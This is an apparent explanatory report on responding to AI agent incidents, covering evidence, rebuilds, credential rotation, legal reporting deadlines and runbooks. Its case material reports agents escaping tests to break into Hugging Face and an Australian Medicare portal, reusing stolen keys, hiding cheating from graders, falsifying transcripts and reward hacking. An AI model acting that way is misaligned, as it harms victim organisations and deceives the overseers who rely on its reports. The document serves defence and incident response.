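CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alarms. On 20 September a faster switch would have saved almost no time, because people were still deciding whether to use it. If the monitor's alert had triggered the stop automatically, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the agent reached the outside service.

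## Reconstructing events and restoring clean systems

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already changed. Responders still have to find out what it did, remove whatever it left behind and decide when the system is safe to use again. They should save the evidence before they clean up, because rebuilding a machine erases most of the traces on it.

### The evidence to save

Ordinary logs record who logged in, which programs ran and which machines connected to each other. From these, a responder can see that an agent deleted a database, but not what the agent had read just before. Investigating an AI system also requires a record of the model's inputs and outputs.

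| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the digest of its files | Which model ran, and whether anyone had altered it |
| Prompts, including the developer's standing instructions | What people asked the model to do |
| Full context at each step | What the model had in front of it when it acted |
| Retrieved documents, as they were at the time | Whether a document contained errors or planted instructions |
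| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did and what the tools returned |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affected the output |
| Agent memory | What the agent carried over from earlier sessions |

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. Customers of a hosted model don't have its files, so they should record the most specific version name the provider offers and the time. A general product name may refer to a different version a week later.

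A model's context is all the text it processes at one step, including earlier messages and tool results. Long-running agents often replace older context with a summary to save space, so the final transcript can omit something the agent saw at the start. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident sometimes abused this summarising to hide their cheating from automated graders. The system should therefore save the context at every step, somewhere the agent can't change it.

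Asking the agent afterwards why it did something is a poor substitute for these records. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and that explanation can be plausible but wrong.

### Why a replay can give a different result

A failure can be hard to reproduce because the model chooses words partly at random. A web page the agent read may also have changed, the provider may have updated the model, or a tool may return a different result. Even with random sampling switched off, small rounding differences can change the output when a server processes several requests together.

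These differences add up over a long agent run. An agent with a 99 percent chance of repeating each of its original actions has only a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of repeating 100 in a row.

The original record is therefore the best evidence of what happened, but replays can help to explain why. Suppose investigators suspect that a retrieved document caused a failure. They run the saved input 1,000 times with the document and 1,000 times without it, and the model fails 50 times with the document and 4 times without it. The document evidently contributed, although the model sometimes fails without it. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and that the response shouldn't wait for certainty. Replays should use simulated tools, because reproducing the failure with real ones could repeat the damage, such as deleting another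 database.

### Logging and privacy

Full prompt logs give investigators the most complete record, but they are also the most intrusive because prompts can contain medical questions, customer files and passwords. Microsoft notes that AI systems often have strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging, limited retention and anonymised inputs. These defaults may leave investigators with too little information to work out how an attack happened or which data the model used. Microsoft advises organisations to resolve this conflict before an incident.

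How long records are kept can determine whether an investigation is possible. Anthropic found its 2026 evaluation incidents in transcripts that were up to about four months old. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the earliest evidence would have been gone. The transcripts came from test runs, so keeping them raised few privacy concerns, but a customer-facing service would find it harder to justify keeping every conversation for that long.

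A reasonable compromise is to keep full conversations for 30 days, and tool calls and version details for a year. An alert would suspend deletion for the sessions involved, and two people would have to approve access to the full text. The organisation would still lose the prompts behind any incident that went unnoticed for more than 30 days.

### How Hugging Face analysed 17,000 events

Hugging Face's security team recovered some of the agents' logs, which few victims can expect to do. The agents ran much of the attack from a third party's server, and the team retrieved the logs from it while shutting the agents out. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, the company says it matched these logs with records from its own dataset workers and other systems. This let it compare what the agents had tried with what had happened on its machines.

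The team ran language-model agents over the log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face, these agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted signs of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real effects from decoy activity.

The attacking agents had split their data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with a key, so a program searching the logs for text that looked like a password missed most of the credentials. noze reports that a simple scan found only 25 percent of the secrets the team recovered after reproducing the key. A company that relied on the simple scan would have left the other three quarters in use, unless it also replaced credentials it had no reason to suspect. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the attackers left many of their encryption keys behind, which made decoding easier.

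Hugging Face claims that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This is plausible, because reviewing 17,600 actions by hand at a minute each would take 293 hours, or more than seven working days for a team of five. But the claim probably refers to a first analysis. The company published its detailed timeline on 27 July, two weeks after it had cut the agents' access, and it had to correct its initial figure for the attack's duration.

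### Checking the analysis

Hugging Face's first disclosure does not explain how people checked the models' output. Some of that output is easy to verify because, according to noze, the attackers' messages included a checksum, a short value calculated from the content. If a decoded message matches its checksum, the decoding is almost certainly right, however the team obtained it.

There is no such test for whether an action had a real effect or was only noise. If people review a random sample of 300 events and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. However, 1 percent of 17,600 events is 176, and one of those could be the theft of customer data. People should therefore check every event that supports an important conclusion, such as which data left the company.

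Planted text can also mislead an analysis model. For example, OpenAI's agents sometimes printed output meant to trick automated graders. Analysis agents should work on copies of the evidence and have no network access.

Outsiders have examined parts of the incident. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, analyses more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. OpenAI (2026) said in July that CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Dubach had found no public results from this work by 16 August. In their review, METR and Redwood Research (METR, 2026) did not set out to verify Hugging Face's log analysis.

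OpenAI's timeline is probably the best check on Hugging Face's, because it draws partly on different records. The two agree on the main sequence but not on every time. noze puts the first administrator-level commands on the third party's server at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates its first confirmed access of this kind to 11:34. OpenAI may lack earlier records, but the seven-and-a-half-hour difference is a good reason not to treat either timeline as exact.

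### Refusals by hosted models

Hugging Face first sent the attack data to commercial models and turned to an open-weight model after the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. noze and Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identify the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company's switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the intrusion.

To analyse an attack, a responder has to submit real attack commands and malicious code and ask what they do. An attacker who wanted to repair or reuse the same code would send a very similar request, so a filter that examines only the text has little basis for allowing the responder's request and blocking the attacker's.

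The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Forkast says the model has 744 billion parameters, or weights, and came out in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to noze, the team used a version compressed to four bits per weight. At that size, the weights take up about 372 gigabytes, compared with almost 1.5 terabytes at sixteen bits. This is still far too large for an ordinary office computer, so a smaller organisation would have to rent servers or find out in advance whether a smaller model is good enough.

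Running the model locally also kept the evidence confidential. The logs referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face says that neither these nor any attacker data left its environment. Using a hosted model would have put a copy of the logs on another company's servers when Hugging Face did not know whose model was attacking it. The local model must run on machines the intruder hasn't reached, and the organisation should vet it for hidden behaviour beforehand.

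The providers' best argument for refusing is that attackers also claim to be defenders. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign deceived Claude by saying it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. A provider that lifted its restrictions for anyone who claimed to be handling an emergency would invite the same trick. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* also points out that the account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face itself.

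Still, the refusals delayed the defenders and did not restrain this attacker, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its tests. Providers can reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance. In the week after the disclosure, SC Media named two access schemes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Verified access helps only responders who have it before the incident, and their attack data would still go to the provider. Attackers would also have more reason to steal a verified account, and the ShinyHunters affiliates have already stolen ordinary AI keys. SANS argues that the fallback should be a model the team has already tested, not a process for requesting exceptions. That seems right for the most urgent work, though a team that also has verified access could use whichever model performed better.

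### Misleading traces and the decision to rebuild

The attacking agents left a lot of misleading evidence, apparently by accident. They had been working on hacking exercises and scattered code from them across Hugging Face's systems. The code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide on a machine and give an intruder lasting control. Red Sky Alliance reports that responders struggled to tell the exercise code from real rootkits and rebuilt any system they had doubts about, around a third of the company's infrastructure. The activity logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent text.

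Some log entries may also record things that never happened. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls these hallucinated log artifacts. If an agent's log mentions a back door on a certain server, responders should check the claim against the server's own records. If those records are complete and contain no new program, the claim is probably false. If they have gaps, responders can't tell and are safer assuming the back door exists.

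Suppose an intruder reached 100 machines and altered 20 of them. Investigators spend eight hours on each machine and have a 95 percent chance of detecting the alteration on each altered one. After 800 hours of work, they have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of finding all 20. Rebuilding each machine from a clean image, the standard copy a company uses to set up its machines, might take an hour, most of it automated. Rebuilding all 100 would also remove changes that nobody had noticed.

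This advantage depends on having clean images and an automated way to install them. Rebuilding does not fix the weakness that let the intruder in, so Hugging Face also had to close the flaws in its dataset processing. Responders usually have to keep databases and uploaded files, which the intruder may also have altered. They no longer have to account for every changed file, but they still have to trace which data left the company and which credentials the intruder saw.

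The images also need checking, since the agents had gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to the code), and that its published images and packages matched their expected digests. OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which triggered an automated job, but that the change never reached production. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face means that no unauthorised change remained.

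### Replacing credentials and finding leftovers

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and making the old one stop working. Responders should rotate every credential the intruder could have read, even if there is no sign of misuse. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's report, these included credentials for databases, cloud services, code repositories, the private network and the messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for outside services. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and began a broader rotation as a precaution. Because the agents held messaging credentials, responders could not safely assume that their own chat was private.

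Responders should remove the intruder's access before issuing new credentials, or the intruder may read those as well. They should then replace signing keys before other credentials. A service signs tokens with a key to mark them as genuine, and it accepts any valid token with the right signature. Anyone with a copy of the key can make new administrator tokens, so revoking the existing tokens is not enough.

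OpenAI's incident on 19 July shows how recovery can go wrong. Agents regained administrator access with a signing key stolen six days earlier. The thieves had left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in a cache that other agents could read without logging in. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same sequence.

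OpenAI points out that the agents that regained access didn't need to keep a hidden program in the system, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. So a search for malicious software could have missed their way back in. Deleting the cached copies of the key would not have been enough either. Agents had also sent the key to an outside site, so only replacing it would have made every copy useless.

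After the July alert, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

Access can outlast the credential that created it. Agents used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. Replacing such a key prevents new enrolments but may leave the existing machine connected, so responders have to remove it separately. The same applies to accounts, open sessions and scheduled jobs that an intruder has created. After rotation, the team should confirm that each old credential fails and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Once the company's own software has stopped using an old credential, any such attempt suggests an intruder, as it would with a canary credential.

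### Restoring a faulty model

If a model misbehaves without an intruder, there may be nothing to clean up, but the team still has to change the model or the software around it. Microsoft does this in three stages. It aims to reduce the harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related problems and extends the protection to thousands of similar items, mostly automatically. It then makes lasting changes to the filters or the model, which can take much longer.

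These are the main options, with rough times.

| Measure | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day or more | Restores that version's own faults |
| Add a filter or change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Users may find inputs it does not cover |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Can introduce new faults |

A rollback should cover the whole configuration, including the instructions and tools. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to outdated instructions, so restoring older weights would not have addressed the cause. Filters are quick to add, but Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs a losing strategy in the long run because adversaries adapt.

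In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers. If agents had done this in 10 percent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 10 cases in 10,000 runs, too many if each could lead to an intrusion.

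Retraining works only if the developer also fixes whatever taught the model the behaviour. OpenAI found a training run in which an agent broke into where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. More training on the same task, with the answer still accessible, would probably reinforce the cheating.

The team can first release its chosen repair to a few users. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, and the repaired version handles 1 percent of them. After three days and 3,000 requests without a failure, the team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Three more days without a failure at 10 percent of traffic add 30,000 requests and lower the limit to about one in 10,000. If the monitor catches only half the failures, each stage has to last twice as long to reach the same limit.

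### What to show before service resumes

OpenAI's restart in July shows that a few failed attempts to get out are weak evidence that a rebuilt system is secure. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but agents got out through a different flaw less than two days later. The failed attempts were evidence that some routes were closed, but they revealed little about the others. A better test would have been to let a team, or a capable model under close supervision, spend a fixed period looking for any way out.

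Before service resumes, someone other than the people who made the repairs should confirm that:

- testers have tried both the original route and new ones, and failed;
- every exposed credential and signing key has a replacement, and the old ones no longer work;
- rebuilt machines match images whose digests the team has checked;
- the faulty behaviour stays below a rate the organisation set in advance, over enough trials to measure it;
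- the monitor detects a simulated repeat of the incident, and the stop works.

Finding no evidence of a problem is informative only if the records would have revealed one. Hugging Face used network traffic logs to rule out bulk copying from an internal database. The absence of such copying in the logs is fairly strong evidence because a large transfer should appear there. The absence of a log entry on a machine that agents controlled would be much weaker evidence, since they could have deleted it.

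After 20 July, OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately before allowing models to run again. It set conditions on the environment, network access, instructions and monitoring, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. A live service may not be able to wait for every check, but it can sometimes return with reduced abilities. For example, an agent could read customer records but need a person's approval to change them.

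## Telling affected parties and regulators in time

Responders usually have to notify other people while they are still investigating. An organisation that an agent has broken into may need to replace passwords and fix a security flaw, and it can do neither until it knows about the intrusion. Some legal deadlines also expire within a day, before anyone has found the cause.

### Who needs to know

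The affected organisation should normally hear first, because it can still reduce the harm. A useful notice gives the times of the activity, the systems and accounts involved, the network addresses the agent used and any credentials it saw. It also names someone who can answer questions at any hour.

If the agent exploited a flaw in someone else's software, the software's maker needs the technical details so it can protect its other customers. These details should be shared privately at first, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers.

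Regulators can connect incidents that victims see as unrelated. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) describes a new form from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that uses a standard vocabulary for attack techniques so that the agency can compare reports. Telling the public can usually wait until the flaw is closed, unless people need to do something, such as change a password.

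### The legal deadlines

Some laws start the reporting deadline when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, and others when it reasonably believes one has occurred. US stock market rules give a listed company four business days from when it determines that an incident is material to investors, which can be well after its engineers found the intrusion. Responders should therefore record when they learned each important fact.

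The table covers the main rules for AI developers, software makers and operators of important services. NIS2 is the EU directive on cybersecurity for those services. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are US state laws on frontier models, the most capable and computationally intensive AI models.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the deadline | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper; in practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
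| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Developers of such models that signed it | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, since August 2025 |
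| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Awareness of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | October 2024, through national laws |
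| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Knowledge or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Organisations in 16 sectors | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Not final |

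CISA estimated that the US rule, as proposed in 2024, would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027. Until then, the 72-hour reporting limit is only a planning assumption for most of these organisations, though other federal rules already bind some of them. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors, for example, must report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

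### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classifies by their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, so the incident-reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a later chapter, formally applies. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 yet. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

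Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally send these reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, within the same time limits.

The delay does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't rely on the delay.

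### Whether an escaped agent counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company and copies source code may cause none of these.

Two OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the reporting threshold is. From 11 May to 2 July 2026, agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. OpenAI filed an incident report, which the Commission acknowledged on 7 September, but the Commission did not disclose when the report had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*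 reports that in another case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki case met the Act's definition. Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, points out that under the code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That makes doubtful cases less risky to report. The code also requires developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, even though they don't have to report them.

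Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these cases. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes an isolated test and attacks a real company does not fit neatly into either kind of testing.

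The American state laws have high thresholds too. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for such deception. The falsified transcripts in OpenAI's July incident come closer to meeting this definition than the intrusion does.

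None of the AI-specific rules in the table requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into. Reports under these rules go to authorities, which may or may not pass on a warning, so the victim could remain uninformed even if the developer meets every deadline.

### A worked example: an intrusion on a Saturday

Suppose an AI developer that has signed the code of practice is running an agent on a Saturday in January 2027. At 10:00 the agent uses a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program to break into the systems of a German cloud provider covered by NIS2. At 14:00 the developer's on-call engineer confirms the intrusion from the logs and stops the run.

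The developer phones the cloud provider at 14:30 and sends the details of the flaw to the software maker. By 16:00 the provider has found the activity in its own logs and judged it significant. The maker confirms the flaw at 18:00.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline starts | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, under NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Saturday 16:00 | Warning by Sunday 16:00, fuller report by Tuesday 16:00 |
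| Cloud provider, if the agent exposed its customers' contact details | Data protection authority | Saturday 16:00 | Tuesday 16:00 |
| Software maker, under the Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Saturday 18:00 | Warning by Sunday 18:00, fuller report by Tuesday 18:00 |
| Developer, under the code of practice, if the breach is serious | AI Office | Saturday 14:00 | Thursday |
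| Developer, under the RAISE Act, if this is a critical safety incident | New York State | Saturday 14:00 | Tuesday 14:00 |
| Developer, under SB 53, on the same condition | California's Office of Emergency Services | Saturday 14:00 | 15 days later |

The first two warnings are due on Sunday, so both companies need someone who can file a report at the weekend. It's unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to report the flaw, because the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and an agent that nobody told to attack anyone may not count. The maker would be safer reporting it, since a real attacker could be using the flaw too.

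Nobody needs to know the cause to meet these deadlines. NIS2's early warning has to indicate only whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. By Saturday afternoon, the developer could already tell the cloud provider:

- when the agent entered, and when the developer stopped it;
- which addresses it used, and which systems and credentials it reached;
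- that the developer doesn't yet know how the agent got out, or whether other agents have the credentials;
- that the next update will come at 20:00, even if there is nothing new.

If the developer had waited until Monday to phone, it would still have met every deadline in the table that applies to it. Before that call, the cloud provider's 24-hour deadline would have started only if the provider had noticed the intrusion itself. Meanwhile, any credentials the agent had copied would have worked for two more days.

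### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia. The site was a statistics portal run by Services Australia for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

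| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email, sent on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to its first reading at Services Australia | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| First reading to the portal going offline, on 15 September | 4 days 4 hours |

OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. OpenAI wrote that the model could run commands on the server without an account or password, and that it had read internal files and created a test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen personal information. The agency's staff then had to confirm the flaw themselves, which took until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

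ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

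Kwon gave the inquiry a plausible reason for the poor choice of channel. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A public inbox is reasonable for reporting an ordinary software flaw, but after an intrusion someone should also phone the agency and the national cybersecurity authority, and keep trying until a person confirms that they have read the notice.

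OpenAI now notifies organisations before it fully understands an incident. KBC reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is searching its agents' test records back to November 2025 for other breaches. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Australia was considering a mandatory reporting law, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

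A federal audit, summarised in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, found that of the 165 data breaches Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between mid-2018 and mid-2025, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning of them. Slow notification is an old problem in organisations of every kind, but the AI companies have also been slow in cases where the victim has no other way to find out.

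OpenAI and the agency also had to agree on when to go public. OpenAI planned to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days. On 18 September the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publication could no longer help anyone attack it, although the agency was still checking its logs. A victim can fairly ask for time to fix a flaw, but a veto with no end date could hide the incident from other organisations with the same weakness.

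### When the incident begins at a supplier

Sometimes a customer first learns of an incident from a supplier, such as a model hub, an AI provider or a testing company, and then depends on the supplier's investigation. Services Australia acknowledges in its plans that it has no legal power to make a breached third party share information, even when the breach exposes credentials the agency issued. Most private customers are in the same position unless their contract gives them a right to the information.

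The customer should call the supplier's security team, not only its sales contact, and ask for:

- the logs of its own account, from the earliest suspicious activity onwards, including logins, network addresses, API calls and any actions by agents;
- a list of every credential the supplier held or could have read, including keys to the customer's own systems;
- the time the supplier cut off the intruder, and how it knows that the access has ended;
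- a suspension of automatic deletion, so that the logs survive the investigation.

The customer should replace the credentials without waiting for the list. In the ShinyHunters case, replacing the AI key stolen from a vendor would have cut short three weeks of misuse, however slowly the vendor investigated. The customer should also search its own logs for any use of those credentials, since the supplier can't see what happened on the customer's systems.

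Some customers have a legal right to be warned. Under the EU's data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Under the proposed American rule, a significant compromise at a third party could require the customer to file its own report.

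Contracts should fill the gaps, and Mondaq advises companies to check that their suppliers will provide the information they need in time. Suppose a contract gives a supplier 72 hours to warn its customer of an intrusion, and the customer then has 24 hours to warn a regulator. The regulator could receive its first warning 96 hours after the supplier noticed the intrusion, even if both met their deadlines. A 12-hour limit in the contract would cut this to 36 hours.

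### Early notice or accurate notice

A developer that waits until it understands an incident can send one correct message. It avoids accusing the wrong company, alarming customers over a false lead or making a mistaken statement that an opponent could later use in court. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability and legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents, among the unresolved questions after the Hugging Face intrusion. If a company reports every weak suspicion, recipients will also learn to ignore its reports.

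The rule for stopping an activity, p > C/(C + H), can also guide when to send a notice. Here p is the probability of an intrusion, C is the cost of investigating a false notice, and H is the extra harm from delaying a true one. If a false notice costs the recipient $4,000 in staff time and a month's delay would cause $400,000 of harm, the developer should send the notice once the probability of an intrusion exceeds about 1 percent. If the harm were only $40,000, the threshold would be about 9 percent. A log that shows an agent running commands on someone else's server puts the probability far above both thresholds.

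OpenAI could have reported the Medicare intrusion in August and sent its review findings later. The extra month it took produced a useful review, which found no sign of access to patient records. But Services Australia didn't need that result to begin checking its portal, and it still had to verify the flaw itself.

Waiting to tell the other party can also slow the investigation, because they may hold the missing evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not realise they were dealing with the same incident until they compared credentials and a server name.

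The most dangerous mistake in an early notice is an unchecked reassurance. If a developer wrongly tells the victim that the agent saw no credentials, the victim may leave stolen ones in use, whereas overstating the intrusion wastes some hours of the victim's time. The first message should therefore contain only what the developer has confirmed from the logs and what is still unknown.

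## What an AI incident runbook should contain

In OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, an agent ran for more than two hours after the alert, partly because staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. A runbook settles such questions in advance. The engineer who answers the page should be able to read it in a minute or two, and two engineers who read it separately should take the same actions.

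### The fields of a runbook

A usable runbook has nine fields. The table fills them in for an invented online pharmacy whose chatbot has started to recommend wrong doses.

| Field | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chatbot gives unsafe advice | Two customers report a wrong dose within an hour, or the daily test finds one |
| Severity test | Assess the impact | Could the dose hurt someone who took it? If yes or unknown, severe |
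| Owner and deputy | AI team | Product engineer on call; support engineer on call after 5 minutes without an answer |
| Authority granted in advance | Escalate as appropriate | The owner may replace the chatbot with a fixed message without asking |
| First actions and time limits | Contain promptly | Block questions about doses within 10 minutes; switch off the chatbot at 30 if wrong answers continue |
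| Evidence to save before each action | Preserve logs | Prompts, retrieved documents and model version, before changing the filter |
| Who is told | Notify stakeholders | Duty pharmacist within 15 minutes; affected customers the same day |
| Conditions for restoring service | When resolved | 3,000 test questions without a wrong dose, and the pharmacist's approval |
| Expiry date | Review regularly | 31 March 2027, or the next change of model |

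Most of these fields are easy to fill in once someone insists on a name or a number. The severity test takes more thought because it must use facts the responder can check within minutes. The pharmacy's engineer won't know how many customers saw a wrong dose, but a pharmacist can quickly tell whether the dose is dangerous.

The evidence field needs a separate entry for each action because different actions destroy different evidence. Clearing an agent's memory erases any text an attacker planted there, while revoking a credential can end the sessions that show who was using it. Each entry also needs a time limit so that saving evidence doesn't delay stopping the system.

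Runbooks for AI systems go out of date quickly, since a new model or tool can change what the system can do. An expiry date on a runbook has little effect unless something happens when it passes. One option is to stop the system from running unattended until someone has reviewed the runbook.

### What the published frameworks tell a responder

Teams can borrow from four published frameworks. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS, released its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* the same year. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* in 2026, and Microsoft describes its own practice on its security blog.

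All four extend ordinary incident response, call for organisations to assign roles before an incident, and allow responders to stop part of a system. They differ in how much of the responder's work they specify.

| Framework | What a responder can use directly | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Playbook outline, table of roles, six sample workflows | Time limits, named owners, a workflow for agents acting without an attacker |
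| OWASP | Severity scores, example time limits, automatic first actions | Event guidance for failures without an attacker |
| AI Safety Institute | A way to divide an agent into parts that can stop separately | The procedures themselves |
| Microsoft | Rules for command, escalation and staged repair | Technical steps, and nearly everything about agents |

CoSAI's playbook outline has six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, containment steps, recovery steps and a communication plan with approved templates. It has no fields for an owner, a time limit or an expiry date. OWASP wants every alert to link to a runbook that names the person on call, gathers evidence and sets out the first hour of triage. Combining the two would give a team most of the nine fields.

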